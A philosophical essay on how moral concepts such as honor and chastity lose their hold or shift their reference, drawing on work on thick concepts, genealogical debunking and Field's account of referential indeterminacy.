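People usually kept a moral demand long after others had argued against it. The case against dueling was old when gentlemen stopped fighting, as Appiah points out, and Augustine had scolded husbands for the double standard nearly 1,400 years before Wollstonecraft did. This suggests that something other than argument ended the concepts of honor and chastity, since one might expect people to drop a demand soon after discovering that it did not bind them. *The dynamics of moral progress* defends a general version of this view against Moody-Adams, arguing that beliefs and practices change together, mainly because people's social, economic and intellectual conditions change.

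The realist can reply that people often ignore a good argument until their interests change. A man may know for twenty years that smoking is bad for him and quit only when cigarettes become too expensive. He quit because of the price, but he was right to quit because of the danger to his lungs, which was just as great when he ignored it. In the same way, an aristocrat who gave up dueling because shopkeepers had taken it up may have done the right thing for a silly reason.

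According to Buchanan and Powell, dueling also lasted partly because the first men to refuse would have faced disgrace, even though most participants recognized how destructive it was. So its long survival does not show that the arguments against it convinced no one. Fear of disgrace does less to explain why disapproval of premarital sex lasted. In 1968 most American women still told pollsters that it was wrong, and a woman can change her opinion without waiting for her neighbors to change theirs.

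I think the realist's reply shows that a concept can rest on a mistake even if nobody gave it up for that reason. But then the mistake did not cause the loss, and the loss was not a refutation. Footbinding was as cruel as its critics said, but if village mothers stopped because factory yarn had made their daughters' handwork worthless, the critics did not end the practice in those villages. Similarly, Buchanan and Powell count a change for the better as moral progress in the full sense only if it improves people's moral capacities or comes about because people exercise them, so an end to footbinding caused by cheap yarn would not qualify.

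### When an origin discredits a concept

People may also turn against a concept when they learn where it came from. Philosophers call this genealogical debunking. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon. A woman who learned that she had the concept of Napoleon only because somebody had slipped her the pill would have reason to suspend those beliefs until she found independent evidence. Because the pill would have worked whether or not Napoleon existed, her discovery removes her grounds for thinking that he lived, but it does not show that he never did. Joyce thinks natural selection gave people concepts such as obligation and virtue in much the same way.

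Queloz thinks that the origin of a concept can also discredit it without casting doubt on any belief. His example of honor comes from the philosopher Francesco Testini. Some social scientists think that honor arose among people who owned cattle or other property that was easy to steal, could do little to prevent theft, and had no strong state to punish thieves. A herder who was known to risk his life over one stolen sheep would lose few sheep. People who can call the police have less need of such a reputation, and to that extent the concept is pointless for them. But they have not learned that the herders' judgments were false, because by the herders' standards a man who let a thief go really had lost honor.

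This origin tells us little about English gentlemen, who had courts but considered it beneath them to go to law. Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, objects to explaining concepts by how they might have arisen in an idealized society, and prefers to ask what they do given their actual history. Liberty Matters' *From courtesy to the global town square?* (2020) quotes Bernard Mandeville, writing in London in 1709, who called the strict observance of honor "a necessary Evil", without which a large nation could not be polite. Someone who wanted a polite nation might take this as a reason to favor honor. Queloz argues in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* that tracing a concept to an important practical need can vindicate it.

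Queloz imagines a young woman who had always supposed that the demand for chastity came from God. She comes to suspect that the concept now mainly serves men who want to restrain women, and she gradually stops considering it when she decides how to live. On Queloz's account, she need not think that she used to be wrong about who was chaste. She can even grant that her neighbors know which women are chaste, though she no longer wants that kind of knowledge.

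Eklund's treatment of "slutty" suggests the harsher verdict that her neighbors' judgments presuppose a falsehood about what women deserve. If he could show this for chastity, she would have refuted the concept as well as lost confidence in it. Queloz's description is safer because it does not require settling whether sexual restraint is a merit. But it understates her doubt about God's command, which is a doubt about a fact. If she had believed in chastity only because of the command, she has lost her grounds for it, much as the woman who took the pill lost hers.

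The effect of her suspicion about men's interests, by contrast, depends on who hears it. Her father might accept the whole history and conclude that he should keep teaching chastity, since he is one of the men who want their daughters restrained. If she had shown him instead that the concept presupposed something false, he would have had as much reason as she did to give it up.

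## When a moral concept counts as eliminated

A person can refuse a concept without claiming to have found a mistake in it. Oscar Wilde did so in April 1895, during his libel prosecution of the Marquess of Queensberry. Queensberry's lawyer, Edward Carson, asked him about "The Priest and the Acolyte", a story in which a priest poisons a boy while using the words of the Anglican sacrament. In the transcript, Famous Trials' *Wilde was questioned on cross-examination by Queensberry's defense attorney, Edward Carson*, Carson asks three times whether Wilde thought the story blasphemous. Wilde answers that it violated every artistic canon of beauty, that the end was wrong, and that he thought it disgusting. When Carson turns to the priest's use of the sacrament, Wilde calls it horrible and adds, "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine." The next day's Evening Herald reported that Wilde did not believe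 in immoral books and thought this story worse than immoral because it was badly written.

If everybody answered as Wilde did, nobody would call anything blasphemous or deny that it was, and people would have eliminated the concept of blasphemy. But Wilde's answer doesn't settle whether the story was blasphemous, and people who reject the old sexual morality face the same question about "She is chaste." Suppose a man says this of his granddaughter Clara, who is unmarried, has never had sex and avoids anything flirtatious. Clara's friend Ruth knows all this but sees no merit in it. Ruth might think his sentence is true, false, neither, or true but not something she should say herself.

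Ruth considers chastity an objectionable thick concept, meaning that she rejects its built-in evaluation. *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials* (Väyrynen 2009) distinguishes this from other complaints about words, such as objecting to one application of a concept. People who dislike hearing grown women called cute, for example, have nothing against calling a puppy cute. Väyrynen also points out that somebody could object to almost any thick concept, as certain fundamentalists might reject "tolerant" as a term of praise. An answer to Ruth's question may therefore apply to words that most people use happily, as well as to a few old-fashioned ones.

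### Whether anyone is chaste if chastity is no merit

In *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, Kyle (2013) defends what he calls the semantic view, that the evaluation is part of what many thick terms mean. On this view, "Clara is chaste" can be true only if Clara is good in some way.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard had proposed a definition of this kind for "lewd" in 1992. He called the outraged shock that goes with finding something lewd "L-censoriousness". On his definition, an act is lewd if it passes certain limits on sexual display and passing them generally warrants L-censoriousness toward the person who does so. The feeling must be warranted either for no further reason or for a reason specific to sexual display. A striptease that deserved censure only because it blocked traffic would therefore not be lewd.

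Eklund (2011) points out in *What are Thick Concepts?* that if sexual display never warrants this feeling, nothing is lewd. By the same reasoning, nobody is chaste if "chaste" means restrained and good for being so. Gibbard knew that some people find "lewd" objectionable, and said that nobody can use the word properly without accepting that limiting sexual display is important. Eklund replies that this explains why such people should avoid the word, but doesn't settle whether sentences containing it are true.

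Kyle's evidence for the semantic view comes from how ordinary sentences sound. "Nancy is generous, and she's not good in any way" sounds nearly as odd as "Jack is a bachelor, and he's not unmarried", and "Nancy is generous, and she's good in a way" sounds redundant. By contrast, someone who says "Some students attended" usually suggests, without stating it, that not all did, so they can add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction or "but not all" without repetition. Kyle finds the same oddness and redundancy with "kind", "courageous", "murder" and "brutal", and thinks "chaste" is probably similar.

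One objection is that Ebenezer Scrooge, who despises generosity, could say that Nancy is generous and not good in any way, and everyone would understand him. Kyle answers that what counts as "a way" depends on who is talking. A clerk at a bus station can truthfully say there is no way to get from Ithaca to New Haven, meaning no way by bus, even though one could drive. In the same way, among people who openly despise generosity, "not good in any way" leaves out the way in which generous people are good. This answer works for Scrooge because generosity is good whatever he thinks of it. It helps Ruth less, because she thinks Clara's restraint is not a merit by any correct standard. If she is right, and the semantic view holds for "chaste", then neither Clara nor anyone else is chaste.

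Eklund thinks this result is hard to accept, because anybody can think of behavior that is plainly lewd. But if some acts are lewd, a different difficulty arises. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who grants that a remark causes offense by showing a lack of respect must also grant that it is rude. Since "rude" is a criticism, she thought that a description could by itself establish an evaluation. By the same argument, a dance that openly displays sexuality is lewd, and therefore to some extent bad. Anyone who sees nothing bad in such dances would then be wrong simply because of what "lewd" means. Refusing to use the word would not help, Eklund observes, because declining to state a fact does not change it.

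Eklund's puzzle is that three plausible claims conflict. Some acts are lewd, the meaning of "lewd" guarantees that lewd acts are bad, and open displays of sexuality need not be bad. He keeps the first and third claims and weakens the second. On his proposal, anyone who fully understands "lewd" accepts by default that lewd acts are bad, but the default can be false. He compares "lewd" to "true". To understand "true", people seem to need the principle that a sentence is true just when things are as it says, but paradoxical sentences such as "This sentence is false" seem to show that the principle has exceptions. A word with a false default can still apply to whatever comes closest to fitting its defaults, so there are lewd acts, and they need not be bad.

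If Eklund is right, Clara's grandfather may well have said something true, and Ruth avoids repeating it because that would suggest that Clara's restraint is a merit. The proposal has two weak points. Some philosophers doubt that understanding a word requires accepting anything in particular, since for almost any basic law of logic there is some competent logician who denies it. It is also unclear how close a fit the proposal requires. If praise is central enough to "chaste", perhaps nothing comes close, and Eklund allows that there may be no fact about whether some objectionable concepts apply to anything.

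Simon Blackburn avoids the puzzle by denying that thick terms have evaluative meanings. His best-known example is the complaint that a carnival was not lewd enough, which listeners easily understand although the speaker treats lewdness as good. He thinks speakers usually convey the evaluation by other means, such as tone of voice, and could express contempt just as well by saying "fat" with a sneer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that the evaluation may come from the word "enough". Calling a paint sample "too red" does not make "red" a word of blame or praise.

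But as Eklund notes, the complaint would also make sense without "enough", if the speaker said that the carnival wasn't lewd. He objects to Blackburn on other grounds. The line "Evil, be thou my good" also reverses the usual evaluation, and few would infer that "evil" and "good" are neutral words. He also imagines people who apply "athletic" to the same individuals as English speakers do, but never as praise. They seem to mean the same by it. If they applied "good" to all the usual things but used it to condemn them, they would not seem to mean what English speakers mean by it. Eklund thinks that "lewd", unlike "athletic", would change its meaning if either its evaluation or its application changed. This is an intuition about briefly described cases, and Blackburn might not share it.

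### The denial test

Ruth could try to disagree with Clara's grandfather by saying, "Clara is not chaste." This sounds wrong, and Väyrynen thinks the reason helps show where the evaluation belongs. People normally deny that someone is chaste for one of two reasons. They may think she has a secret lover, or they may agree that she abstains but think chastity also rules out wanting to do otherwise. Both reasons take for granted that chastity is worth having, so neither explains Ruth's disagreement.

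The old language of honor worked in a similar way. If a critic of dueling in 1840 had said of an insulted officer, "He was not bound in honor to fight," people would probably have taken him to mean that the insult was trivial or that the man who had insulted the officer was no gentleman. Both are judgments made within the code of honor.

Väyrynen uses this reluctance against the semantic view. If "Clara is chaste" were false because restraint is no merit, then "Clara is not chaste" would be true and Ruth should be willing to say it, but people like her usually aren't. He thinks they are also reluctant to say, "If abstaining from extramarital sex is chaste, so is not desiring it," though on the semantic view the false first half should make this harmless. "Not" and "if" affect what a sentence asserts but generally leave its presuppositions in place. "Ann hasn't stopped smoking," for example,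 still presupposes that Ann used to smoke. Väyrynen infers that the praise in "chaste" is not one of the conditions for "Clara is chaste" to be true.

Ruth might be willing to say, "Clara isn't chaste; holding back doesn't make anyone good." Väyrynen thinks "not" here rejects the wording without denying any facts about Clara. People use it the same way when they say "He's not rich, he's filthy rich," or correct someone's pronunciation of "police".

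Kyle has a simpler explanation of Ruth's reluctance. "Smith is not happy" is literally true if Smith feels neither happy nor unhappy, but listeners take it to mean that he is unhappy. Linguists call this negative strengthening. "Clara is not chaste" likewise suggests that she is unchaste, and Ruth rejects that judgment as much as the praise. So she may avoid the denial even though it is true. She can make it if she adds "but she isn't unchaste either," which removes the suggestion. Kyle explains Wilde's refusal in the same way. If Wilde had said that the story was not blasphemous, he would have suggested that it was somewhat reverent. As for the conditional, people who say "if" usually suggest that what follows may be true, and Ruth doesn't want to suggest that abstinence may be chaste.

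Kyle's reply seems to leave the test with little force, since both philosophers can now explain why "Clara is not chaste" sounds wrong. Concessions are better evidence. Someone who said "Clara may well be chaste, but she shows no sexual restraint" would seem not to know what "chaste" means. But "Clara may well be chaste, but she is no better for it" sounds like an intelligible opinion, and on the semantic view it should sound contradictory, at least when the listeners value chastity. Väyrynen admits that he is least certain of his judgments about such concessions. Some speakers, including Gibbard, are unwilling to call the original sentence true but misleading.

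The table shows what each account implies if Clara is as restrained as her grandfather believes and Ruth is right that restraint is not a merit.

| Where the praise belongs | "Clara is chaste" | "Clara is not chaste" | "Clara may be chaste, but she is no better for it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what the sentence asserts | False | True, but suggests that she is unchaste | Contradictory, unless the listeners already reject chastity |
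| In a presupposition that must hold for the sentence to be true or false | Neither | Neither | Concedes a truth that the sentence cannot have |
| In something speakers convey without asserting it | True, but misleading | False, and also misleading | Acceptable |

The last row fits the concessions best, but nobody has fully explained how speakers convey the praise. They might presuppose it. People normally presuppose what they expect their listeners to accept, though, and a priest who calls Clara chaste in front of unbelievers knows that they do not accept the value of chastity. On this account he would be speaking inappropriately on purpose, but he seems to be making a sincere claim that they can dispute. Kyle adds that some uses of thick words presuppose no evaluation. A man who says that Nancy isn't generous, and admires her for being careful with money, does not presuppose that generous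 people are good. Yet it would still sound odd to reply that Nancy is generous and not good in any way.

Another candidate is implicature, which is what speakers suggest beyond what they say. Someone who answers a phone call for Bob with "He's in the shower" suggests that Bob can't talk. Listeners work this out from the situation, and the speaker can easily take it back. The praise in "chaste" is harder to take back. A speaker who calls abstinence chaste and then denies having praised it sounds odd, and stating the praise outright sounds redundant, as Kyle found with "generous". Other implicatures come with particular words. For example, the "but" in "Sue is British but brave" suggests that British people are seldom brave. If "chaste" worked like this, a listener could not easily agree with a sentence that used it while rejecting the praise, and Ruth's concession would sound worse than it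 does.

Another possibility is that "chaste" includes the evaluation only on some occasions. Väyrynen finds this no better, because if the grandfather's remark included the evaluation, Ruth's "yes, but" would contradict itself, and if it did not, she would be objecting to something he hadn't said. He does not choose among the remaining accounts and allows that different ones may suit different words, which seems right. Kyle's case is strong for "murder" and "kind", where hardly anyone rejects the evaluation. For "chaste", believers and critics often agree about whom the word fits and disagree about whether it matters, so Ruth probably does best to regard the sentence as true but not say it herself.

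### Keeping the description without the praise

If "Clara is chaste" is true, people who drop the word "chaste" stop stating a truth. John McDowell's "disentangling argument" of 1981, which Williams followed, is a reason to doubt that they could state it in neutral terms instead. If a neutral description alone determined whom "chaste" applies to, an outsider who saw no point in sexual restraint could learn the word by watching insiders use it. McDowell thinks such an outsider could not keep up with new cases. When bicycles became popular, for example, people could ask whether a chaste woman would ride one, and a list of everything previously called chaste would not have mentioned bicycles.

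According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument works against any theory on which some neutral description covers exactly the same cases as the thick concept, even if that description is not part of the concept's meaning. "Water" and "H₂O," for example, refer to the same stuff, although people used the word "water" for centuries without knowing any chemistry.

Unlike McDowell's outsider, Ruth knows what Clara's grandfather admires and can predict what would disappoint him. Väyrynen thinks that a person could use "chaste" for years, come to believe that she had been misjudging people all along, and still have the concept as a disengaged user. He adds that if the praise is not part of the truth conditions, there is a sense in which it can be separated from the rest after all. But a philosopher might separate the two in theory and still have no neutral word for what remains.

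The ordinary substitutes for "chaste" don't cover all the same people. "Celibate" fits a priest who keeps his vow but not a faithful wife with five children. "Faithful" fits the wife but hardly fits Clara, who has nobody to be faithful to. Ruth can describe any one of these people completely without the word "chaste". But if McDowell is right, she can't say in neutral terms what they all have in common. She may not mind, because she doesn't think the grouping matters.

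A historian of Victorian marriage does need the grouping, and Hare's solution was to put such words in inverted commas. Gibbard imagines a people called the Bulli, who say "wumpua" to praise the kind of violence that others call brutal. If a policeman kicks a man who is already on the ground, an English speaker can tell the Bulli that the arrest was "wumpua" but that unnecessary violence deserves no praise. Väyrynen thinks this makes sense even if English has no neutral word for the same acts. The quoted word relies on the Bulli's way of sorting acts, so it is useful only to people who know how the Bulli would sort them.

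McDowell's argument also allows that descriptions can sometimes settle who is chaste. As Eklund points out, philosophers who doubt that they can analyze knowledge into parts still agree that people can know only what is true. Similarly, a full enough account of a nun who has gladly kept her vow for forty years leaves no doubt that "chaste" applies to her, even if no neutral formula covers every case. So elimination would hinder historians less than McDowell's argument might suggest. They could still identify the clear cases, but they would have trouble judging doubtful ones, such as the cyclist.

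### Dropping a word and dropping a concept

People who give up a concept because it applies to nothing need only stop using it to describe the world, except to deny that anything fits it. They do not have to forget it. Chemists abandoned phlogiston long ago, but they can still say "There is no phlogiston," and understanding that sentence requires some idea of what phlogiston was supposed to be.

Ruth has no comparable sentence, because "Nobody is chaste" sounds like a complaint about how badly everyone behaves. Väyrynen takes the critics' unwillingness to say such things as evidence that "chaste" does apply to people. He also thinks that using an objectionable concept is a worse fault than talking about Bigfoot. Kyle's explanation of "not chaste" seems to cover "Nobody is chaste" as well, because denying that people are chaste suggests the opposite of "chaste", while "phlogiston" has no opposite.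 Either way, critics of chastity have little choice but to avoid the word, as Wilde did. This makes the end of a moral concept harder to date than the end of a chemical one, since chemists publish their denials and people who avoid a word leave no record of it.

Avoiding a word is also not enough to eliminate its concept. If Ruth stopped saying "chaste" but began to think less of women who were not "respectable", and meant the same thing by the new word, she would only have changed her vocabulary. In 1958 Anscombe described the opposite case, in which people keep using a word without what once gave it sense. She thought that talk of what one "morally ought" to do came from belief in a divine lawgiver, and that people kept talking this way after they had lost the belief. It was as though they still spoke of criminals after forgetting that there had ever been courts. She recommended giving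 up the phrase "morally ought".

The philosopher Herman Cappelen made a similar recommendation in 2023 about "democracy" and "democratic". Kazankov (2025), in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, lists his four reasons: the words probably have no settled meaning, they lead to disputes in which people talk past each other, politicians exploit them, and other words would work better. Cappelen grants that most people would count Norway, but not North Korea, as a democracy. But he doubts that speakers have ever settled which of a country's decisions matter, how many of them the people must make, by what procedure, or in what kind of society.

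Kazankov replies that the meaning of the words is at least partly settled. He thinks that nearly everyone, from dictionary editors to rival political theorists, agrees that a system is more democratic, other things being equal, if it lets people influence decisions through fair procedures. Even rulers who rig elections usually try to make them look fair. He also thinks the words are useful because they lead people to consider elections, a free press and the rights of minorities together, and to notice when these conflict. He admits that this agreement does not settle how fair a system must be to count as a democracy.

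Cappelen's main complaint does not apply to "chaste", which has a clear enough meaning. Clara's grandfather and Ruth are not talking past each other when they disagree about whether restraint is a merit. "Race" is a better comparison. Kazankov considers it a more serious candidate for abandonment because many people associate it with false and harmful beliefs. He would still ask whether people can free the word from those beliefs, and whether it does enough good to keep. If they cannot, he suggests limiting it to special purposes, such as research on racism, or replacing it with a term like "racialised group". The use of "chaste" has become limited in a similar way among people who now meet it mainly in old novels and books about the past.

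Kazankov's argument from usefulness can also count against a word. "Chaste" combines Clara's clothes, conversation, desires and sexual history into a single judgment of her, much as "democratic" combines the features of a political system. Her grandfather values the word for combining these things, and Ruth objects to it for the same reason. If enough people come to agree with Ruth, they may eliminate the concept without deciding whether the sentences that used it were true.

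Wilde's own refusal did little to eliminate the concept of blasphemy. Carson went on to read the story aloud in court, and blasphemy remained a crime in England until 2008.

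## When the word stays and its reference shifts

People rarely call anyone chaste any more, but they still talk about honor. A student who signs an honor code today promises not to cheat, and nobody expects her to fight a duel if a classmate calls her a liar. A historian who reads that an officer of 1800 "was bound in honor to fight" has to know what "honor" referred to before she can say whether this was true. The officer's friends may never have settled what the word referred to. The philosopher Hartry Field studied a problem of the same kind in physics.

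### Newton's "mass"

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Field asked what Isaac Newton's word "mass" referred to. Relativity distinguishes two quantities that Newton did not. An object's proper mass is the same at any speed. Its relativistic mass is its proper mass divided by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is its speed and *c* is the speed of light, so it increases with speed. At 60 percent of the speed of light, an object with a proper mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. For a one-kilogram cannonball in flight, the two differ by about a billionth of a gram, so Newton had no reason to tell them apart.

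Newton believed that an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. He also believed that an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton meant, and that his word partially referred to both. In ordinary ambiguity, someone who says "bank" means either a riverside or a business on each occasion, whereas every use of Newton's "mass" was divided between the same two quantities. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) also describes W. V. Quine's broader claim that nothing ever determines whether a foreigner's word refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

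Field's rule for such words is that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible choice of referent, and false if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is indeterminate, meaning neither true nor false. Frost-Arnold and Beebe illustrate the rule in *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language* with Fred, who buys an ant colony, believes that it contains only one big ant, and names that ant Charley. In fact there are two big ants. "Charley is an ant" is true because both are ants. "Charley weighs over 100 kilograms" is false because neither does. If only one of them is eating, "Charley is eating" is indeterminate.

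By this rule, if Newton had weighed an object and reported its mass, his report would have been true, since an object at rest on a scale has the same mass in either sense. His claim about momentum is indeterminate, and so is his claim that mass doesn't depend on speed. But the two claims together are false, because one of them is false whichever referent we choose.

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton referred to proper mass all along. Field's rule also makes the identity statement "Charley is the ant on the left" indeterminate, which is awkward because a name that belongs to two ants can hardly be the name of just one. Frost-Arnold and Beebe asked ordinary speakers to judge sentences with names like this, and found that people treat such names as able to refer to one or more things. This counts against the view that such names refer to nothing, but it doesn't show that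 Field's rule is right.

### Standing and integrity

In 1800, "honor" had at least two candidate referents: a gentleman's standing among his peers and his integrity, meaning his faithfulness to his own principles. Pitt-Rivers, in *The code of Honour*, writes that moral philosophers commonly treat honor as a state of conscience equivalent to the absence of self-reproach, which would make each man the only judge of his own honor.

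Suppose one officer calls another a liar at dinner in 1800, and the insulted man sincerely believes dueling is a sin. The table applies Field's rule to three things people might have said about him.

| Sentence | Honor as standing | Honor as integrity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was bound in honor to fight" | True, because his fellow officers would despise him for refusing | False, because his conscience forbids it | Indeterminate |
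| "He was bound in honor to pay his gambling debts" | True, because gentlemen shunned a man who did not pay | True, because he had given his word | True |
| "They caught him cheating at cards, but he kept his honor" | False | False | False |

The result for the first sentence depends on what the officer believed. If he had believed, as many officers did, that a gentleman ought to answer an insult, his integrity would have required him to fight too, and the sentence would be true. Newton's pair of claims also has a parallel here. Suppose a friend said that the devout officer was bound in honor to fight, and added that honor is a matter for a man's own conscience. Each remark is true if "honor" refers to one candidate and false if it refers to the other, so the conjunction is false whichever it refers to.

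Field's account fits honor less well than mass in one respect. Newton could not have noticed that he was treating two quantities as one, but a devout officer who was insulted could see that defending his reputation might conflict with acting virtuously. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 already gave separate senses of "honour" for reputation and for nobleness of mind. When people distinguished the two, the word was merely ambiguous, and each speaker could have meant one or the other.

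Philip Kitcher (1982) offers a model for such cases in his work on conceptual change in genetics. He gives a scientific term a "reference potential", the range of ways in which its uses can get their referents. On this model, when a colonel warns a subaltern that his honor won't survive another refusal, and the subaltern replies that his honor is safe, the colonel is referring to the subaltern's standing and the subaltern to his own integrity. Kitcher's model fits quarrels like this one better than Field's does. Field's fits remarks like the one about gambling debts, where the speaker had no occasion to choose between standing and integrity.

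### An old concept with new demands, or a new concept

On Appiah's reading, the British kept one concept of honor, a right to respect under some code, and changed the code. Similarly, owning slaves in Jamaica was legal in 1800 and is illegal now because the law changed, not the meaning of "legal". If "honor" works the same way, "He was bound in honor to fight" could have been true of an insulted officer in 1800 and be false of one today, with no change in what "honor" refers to. Alternatively, the old concept may have gone out of use and people began using "honor" for a new one, something like integrity.

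One way to decide whether a word now expresses a new concept is to ask whether the things its earlier users thought obviously true are still true as the word is used today. Suppose a colonel who fought a duel in 1810 met the students who run the honor system at the University of Virginia. They would agree that a man who breaks his word loses his honor. But the colonel would also think it obvious that a man loses his honor if he lets others call him a coward, and that a gentleman need not answer a shopkeeper's insult. The students would reject both claims. The more of his obvious truths they reject, the stronger the case for a new concept. A single rejected claim is weak evidence, since people once thought it obvious that whales were fish, and they were still talking about whales.

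Another useful test is whether earlier users would accept the later view as a correction. If the students told the colonel that honor requires only honesty, he would probably reply that they had changed the subject. The British army's 1844 declaration that honorable men apologize for their insults was easier to accept. Officers could already apologize after the shots under the dueling code, so the army was asking them to apologize sooner.

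But people can refuse a correction that is right. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, quotes Thomas Kuhn on those who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved. Kuhn thought that a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth", so Copernicus had to change the word's meaning. Yet Copernicus and his critics were surely talking about the same planet.

Old disputes are probably better evidence, because people who share a concept can continue an argument that others began. The colonel and the students could argue about whether a soldier who fled a battle unseen had lost his honor. But they could not continue an argument about whether a gentleman may refuse a challenge from a merchant, because the students would see nothing to decide.

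These tests favor Appiah's reading for the 1840s, when officers were still arguing about what a gentleman owed another gentleman who had insulted him, and kept most of the old assumptions. The students seem better described as using the old word for a new concept. The word shifted from the old concept to the new one somewhere between these two cases, though not necessarily in any particular year.

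Norton's main argument helps explain how this could happen without anyone deciding on it. He thinks a word's reference shifts easily when its possible referents are close together, but not when they are far apart. If coins weigh about five grams each, a bag that weighs 51 or 52 grams contains ten coins, so a small weighing error doesn't change the count. Jews, Christians and Muslims give conflicting accounts of Jerusalem, but they all refer to the same city, since no other city nearby fits most of what they say. Norton wrote about scientific terms, but the possible referents of "honor" are plainly close together. They include reputation, rank, courage, integrity and self-respect, so a modest change in what people believe about honor can shift the word from one to another.

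### Berger on honor and dignity

The sociologist Peter Berger thought honor had become obsolete and dignity had replaced it. In a 1970 article, he compared honor with chastity, since a person who claims to have lost either is more likely to amuse people than to win their sympathy. *Teaching Honor and Dignity* quotes his account of how honor differs from dignity. Honor expresses status, unites social equals and draws "a demarcation line against inferiors". Dignity belongs to the humanity that remains when a person's social roles are taken away. If someone calls a colonel a liar, the colonel's honor suffers until he answers. On the newer view, the insult still wrongs him, but it cannot lower his dignity, which is equal to his servant's.

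Berger attributed the change to a change in institutions. In a society with firm ranks and stable institutions, a man learned who he was from his place as a lord, an officer or the head of a family, and honor set the standard for living up to it. Modern people change jobs and towns, and their institutions seem less solid to them, so they look for their real selves behind their roles. A concept that protects the person then becomes more useful to them than one that protects the role. Berger expected honor to last longest in groups that still rank their members, such as the armed forces and old professions like medicine and law.

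If he is right, dignity replaced honor without taking its name, and the word whose reference shifted was "dignity". It once referred to high rank or office, a sense that survives in "dignitary", and it now refers to something everyone has.

Berger's contrast between honor and dignity is too sharp if honor was also a matter of conscience, a view that Pitt-Rivers reports is common among moral philosophers. A man who judged his own honor by his intentions was already considering more than what others thought of his role. Dignity could even count as a kind of honor on Appiah's definition, as a right to respect under a code that covers all human beings.

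Dignity also serves only some of the purposes honor once did. A soldier cannot lose his dignity by running away, so fear of losing it gives him no reason to stand and fight. Reputation and professional pride now give him such reasons, and people have neither simply by being human, apart from their roles.

The institutional explanation fits the end of dueling in Britain only loosely. Officers stopped dueling in the 1840s, when the army and the aristocracy were still strong, and the army pushed them to stop. Berger could answer that industry and city life were already weakening the old social ranks, but such a slow cause is hard to test against specific dates.

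Honor also has living defenders. The philosopher Tamler Sommers recommends it in a book, and The Fortnightly Review (2018) described him as spreading a gospel about an old concept. This partly supports Berger, because people seldom need to be converted to something they already live by. It counts against him only if he meant that nobody could take up honor again. A more serious difficulty for him is that families in some places still kill for honor, so the concept is far from obsolete there.

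### The narrowing of "virtue"

A word's reference can also narrow. Morgan (2024), in *Hermeneutical Disarmament*, gives the example of "meat", which once referred to food in general. People used it so often for animal flesh that it came to refer only to that.

"Virtue" narrowed in a similar way, but mainly when people spoke of women. In general it meant moral excellence of any kind, while in the eighteenth century a woman's virtue often meant only her chastity. In Samuel Richardson's novel *Pamela; or, Virtue Rewarded* (1740), a servant resists her master's attempts to seduce her until he marries her. Pamela is also honest and pious, but the marriage is her reward for refusing him. Wollstonecraft complained in 1792 that if a woman's honor, "as it is absurdly called", was safe, she could neglect every social duty.

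Suppose a neighbor in 1750 says "She has lost her virtue" about a kind and truthful girl whose lover has left her. The sentence is true if "virtue" refers to chastity and false if it refers to moral excellence, most of which she has kept. Field's rule would make the sentence indeterminate, but ambiguity is often the simpler explanation. The same neighbor could praise a general's virtue without considering the general's love affairs, so the neighbor was probably using the word in two senses.

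Some speakers may have believed that a woman's goodness depended on her chastity, so that she could not lose one without losing the other. Like Newton, they would have had no reason to separate the two candidate referents, and Field's account describes them well.

The narrow sense has since faded. "Woman of easy virtue" now sounds like a joke, and most people who talk about virtue mean good character in either sex. So a word can narrow and widen again. "Virtue" could regain its wide sense because moralists and preachers had kept using it that way, whereas English speakers stopped using "meat" for food in general, including bread.

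### What people can no longer say

Most changes of meaning do no harm. When "meat" stopped meaning food in general, Morgan notes, people could say "food" instead. He calls it "hermeneutical disarmament" when a change of meaning leaves people less able to understand or communicate something. The harm is communicative if they understand it but can't convey it to others, and cognitive if they understand it less well themselves.

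Morgan's main example is "emotional labour", a term the sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined for the work of managing one's own feelings to produce feelings in customers, as when a flight attendant stays friendly to a hostile passenger. Popular writers later applied it to housework and to keeping up family relationships. Morgan imagines Bella, who serves customers and knows only the term's later sense. She finds it hard to stay friendly with rude people, concludes that she is ill-suited to the job, and blames herself. She also misses the chance to join her colleagues in asking for recognition and pay.

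An obvious objection is that people can use other words or describe what they mean. Morgan replies that another word may not make the same connections. "Woke" once described Black Americans who were alert to racist injustice, and "alert to racial injustice" omits the idea of waking up. New terms also take work to invent and spread, and a long description may lose the listener's attention. Bella cannot use any of these remedies because she never learned the idea she would need to describe.

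Some people change a word's meaning on purpose. "Libertarian" was once a name for left-wing anarchists who opposed private property, until defenders of private property took it over. One of them, Murray Rothbard, was pleased that his side had "captured a crucial word from the enemy". But Morgan does not think losing a word's old meaning is always bad. Since "marriage" came to include same-sex couples, people who value only unions of a man and a woman have lost a convenient word for those unions, and he welcomes this.

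The shift in "honor" probably left a few people without a word they needed. A teenager who feels that he can't let an insult pass has no respectable word for what he stands to lose. He may talk about respect, but his teacher is likely to hear wounded vanity, and he may come to see it that way himself. A gentleman of 1800 would have understood that the teenager was afraid of losing his place among the people whose opinion mattered to him. Most people, though, no longer need the word in that sense, and historians can write "standing among his peers" when they do.

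Catholics have a clearer complaint about "chaste". Their church asks married couples to be chaste too, so a priest who tells an engaged couple to be chaste after the wedding will probably have to explain that he isn't asking them to give up sex. "Faithful" is the nearest substitute, but it leaves out how the couple treat each other.

### What fixes the reference of a thick term

Field took his two candidates from relativity theory, which defines both kinds of mass exactly. No theory of honor has the authority to settle the candidates in this way, so whoever applies the rule to honor has to choose them. Adding a candidate can make a true or false sentence indeterminate, but it can never make a true sentence false. If courage in battle were a third candidate for "honor", the remark about gambling debts would become indeterminate, because a brave man may leave his debts unpaid.

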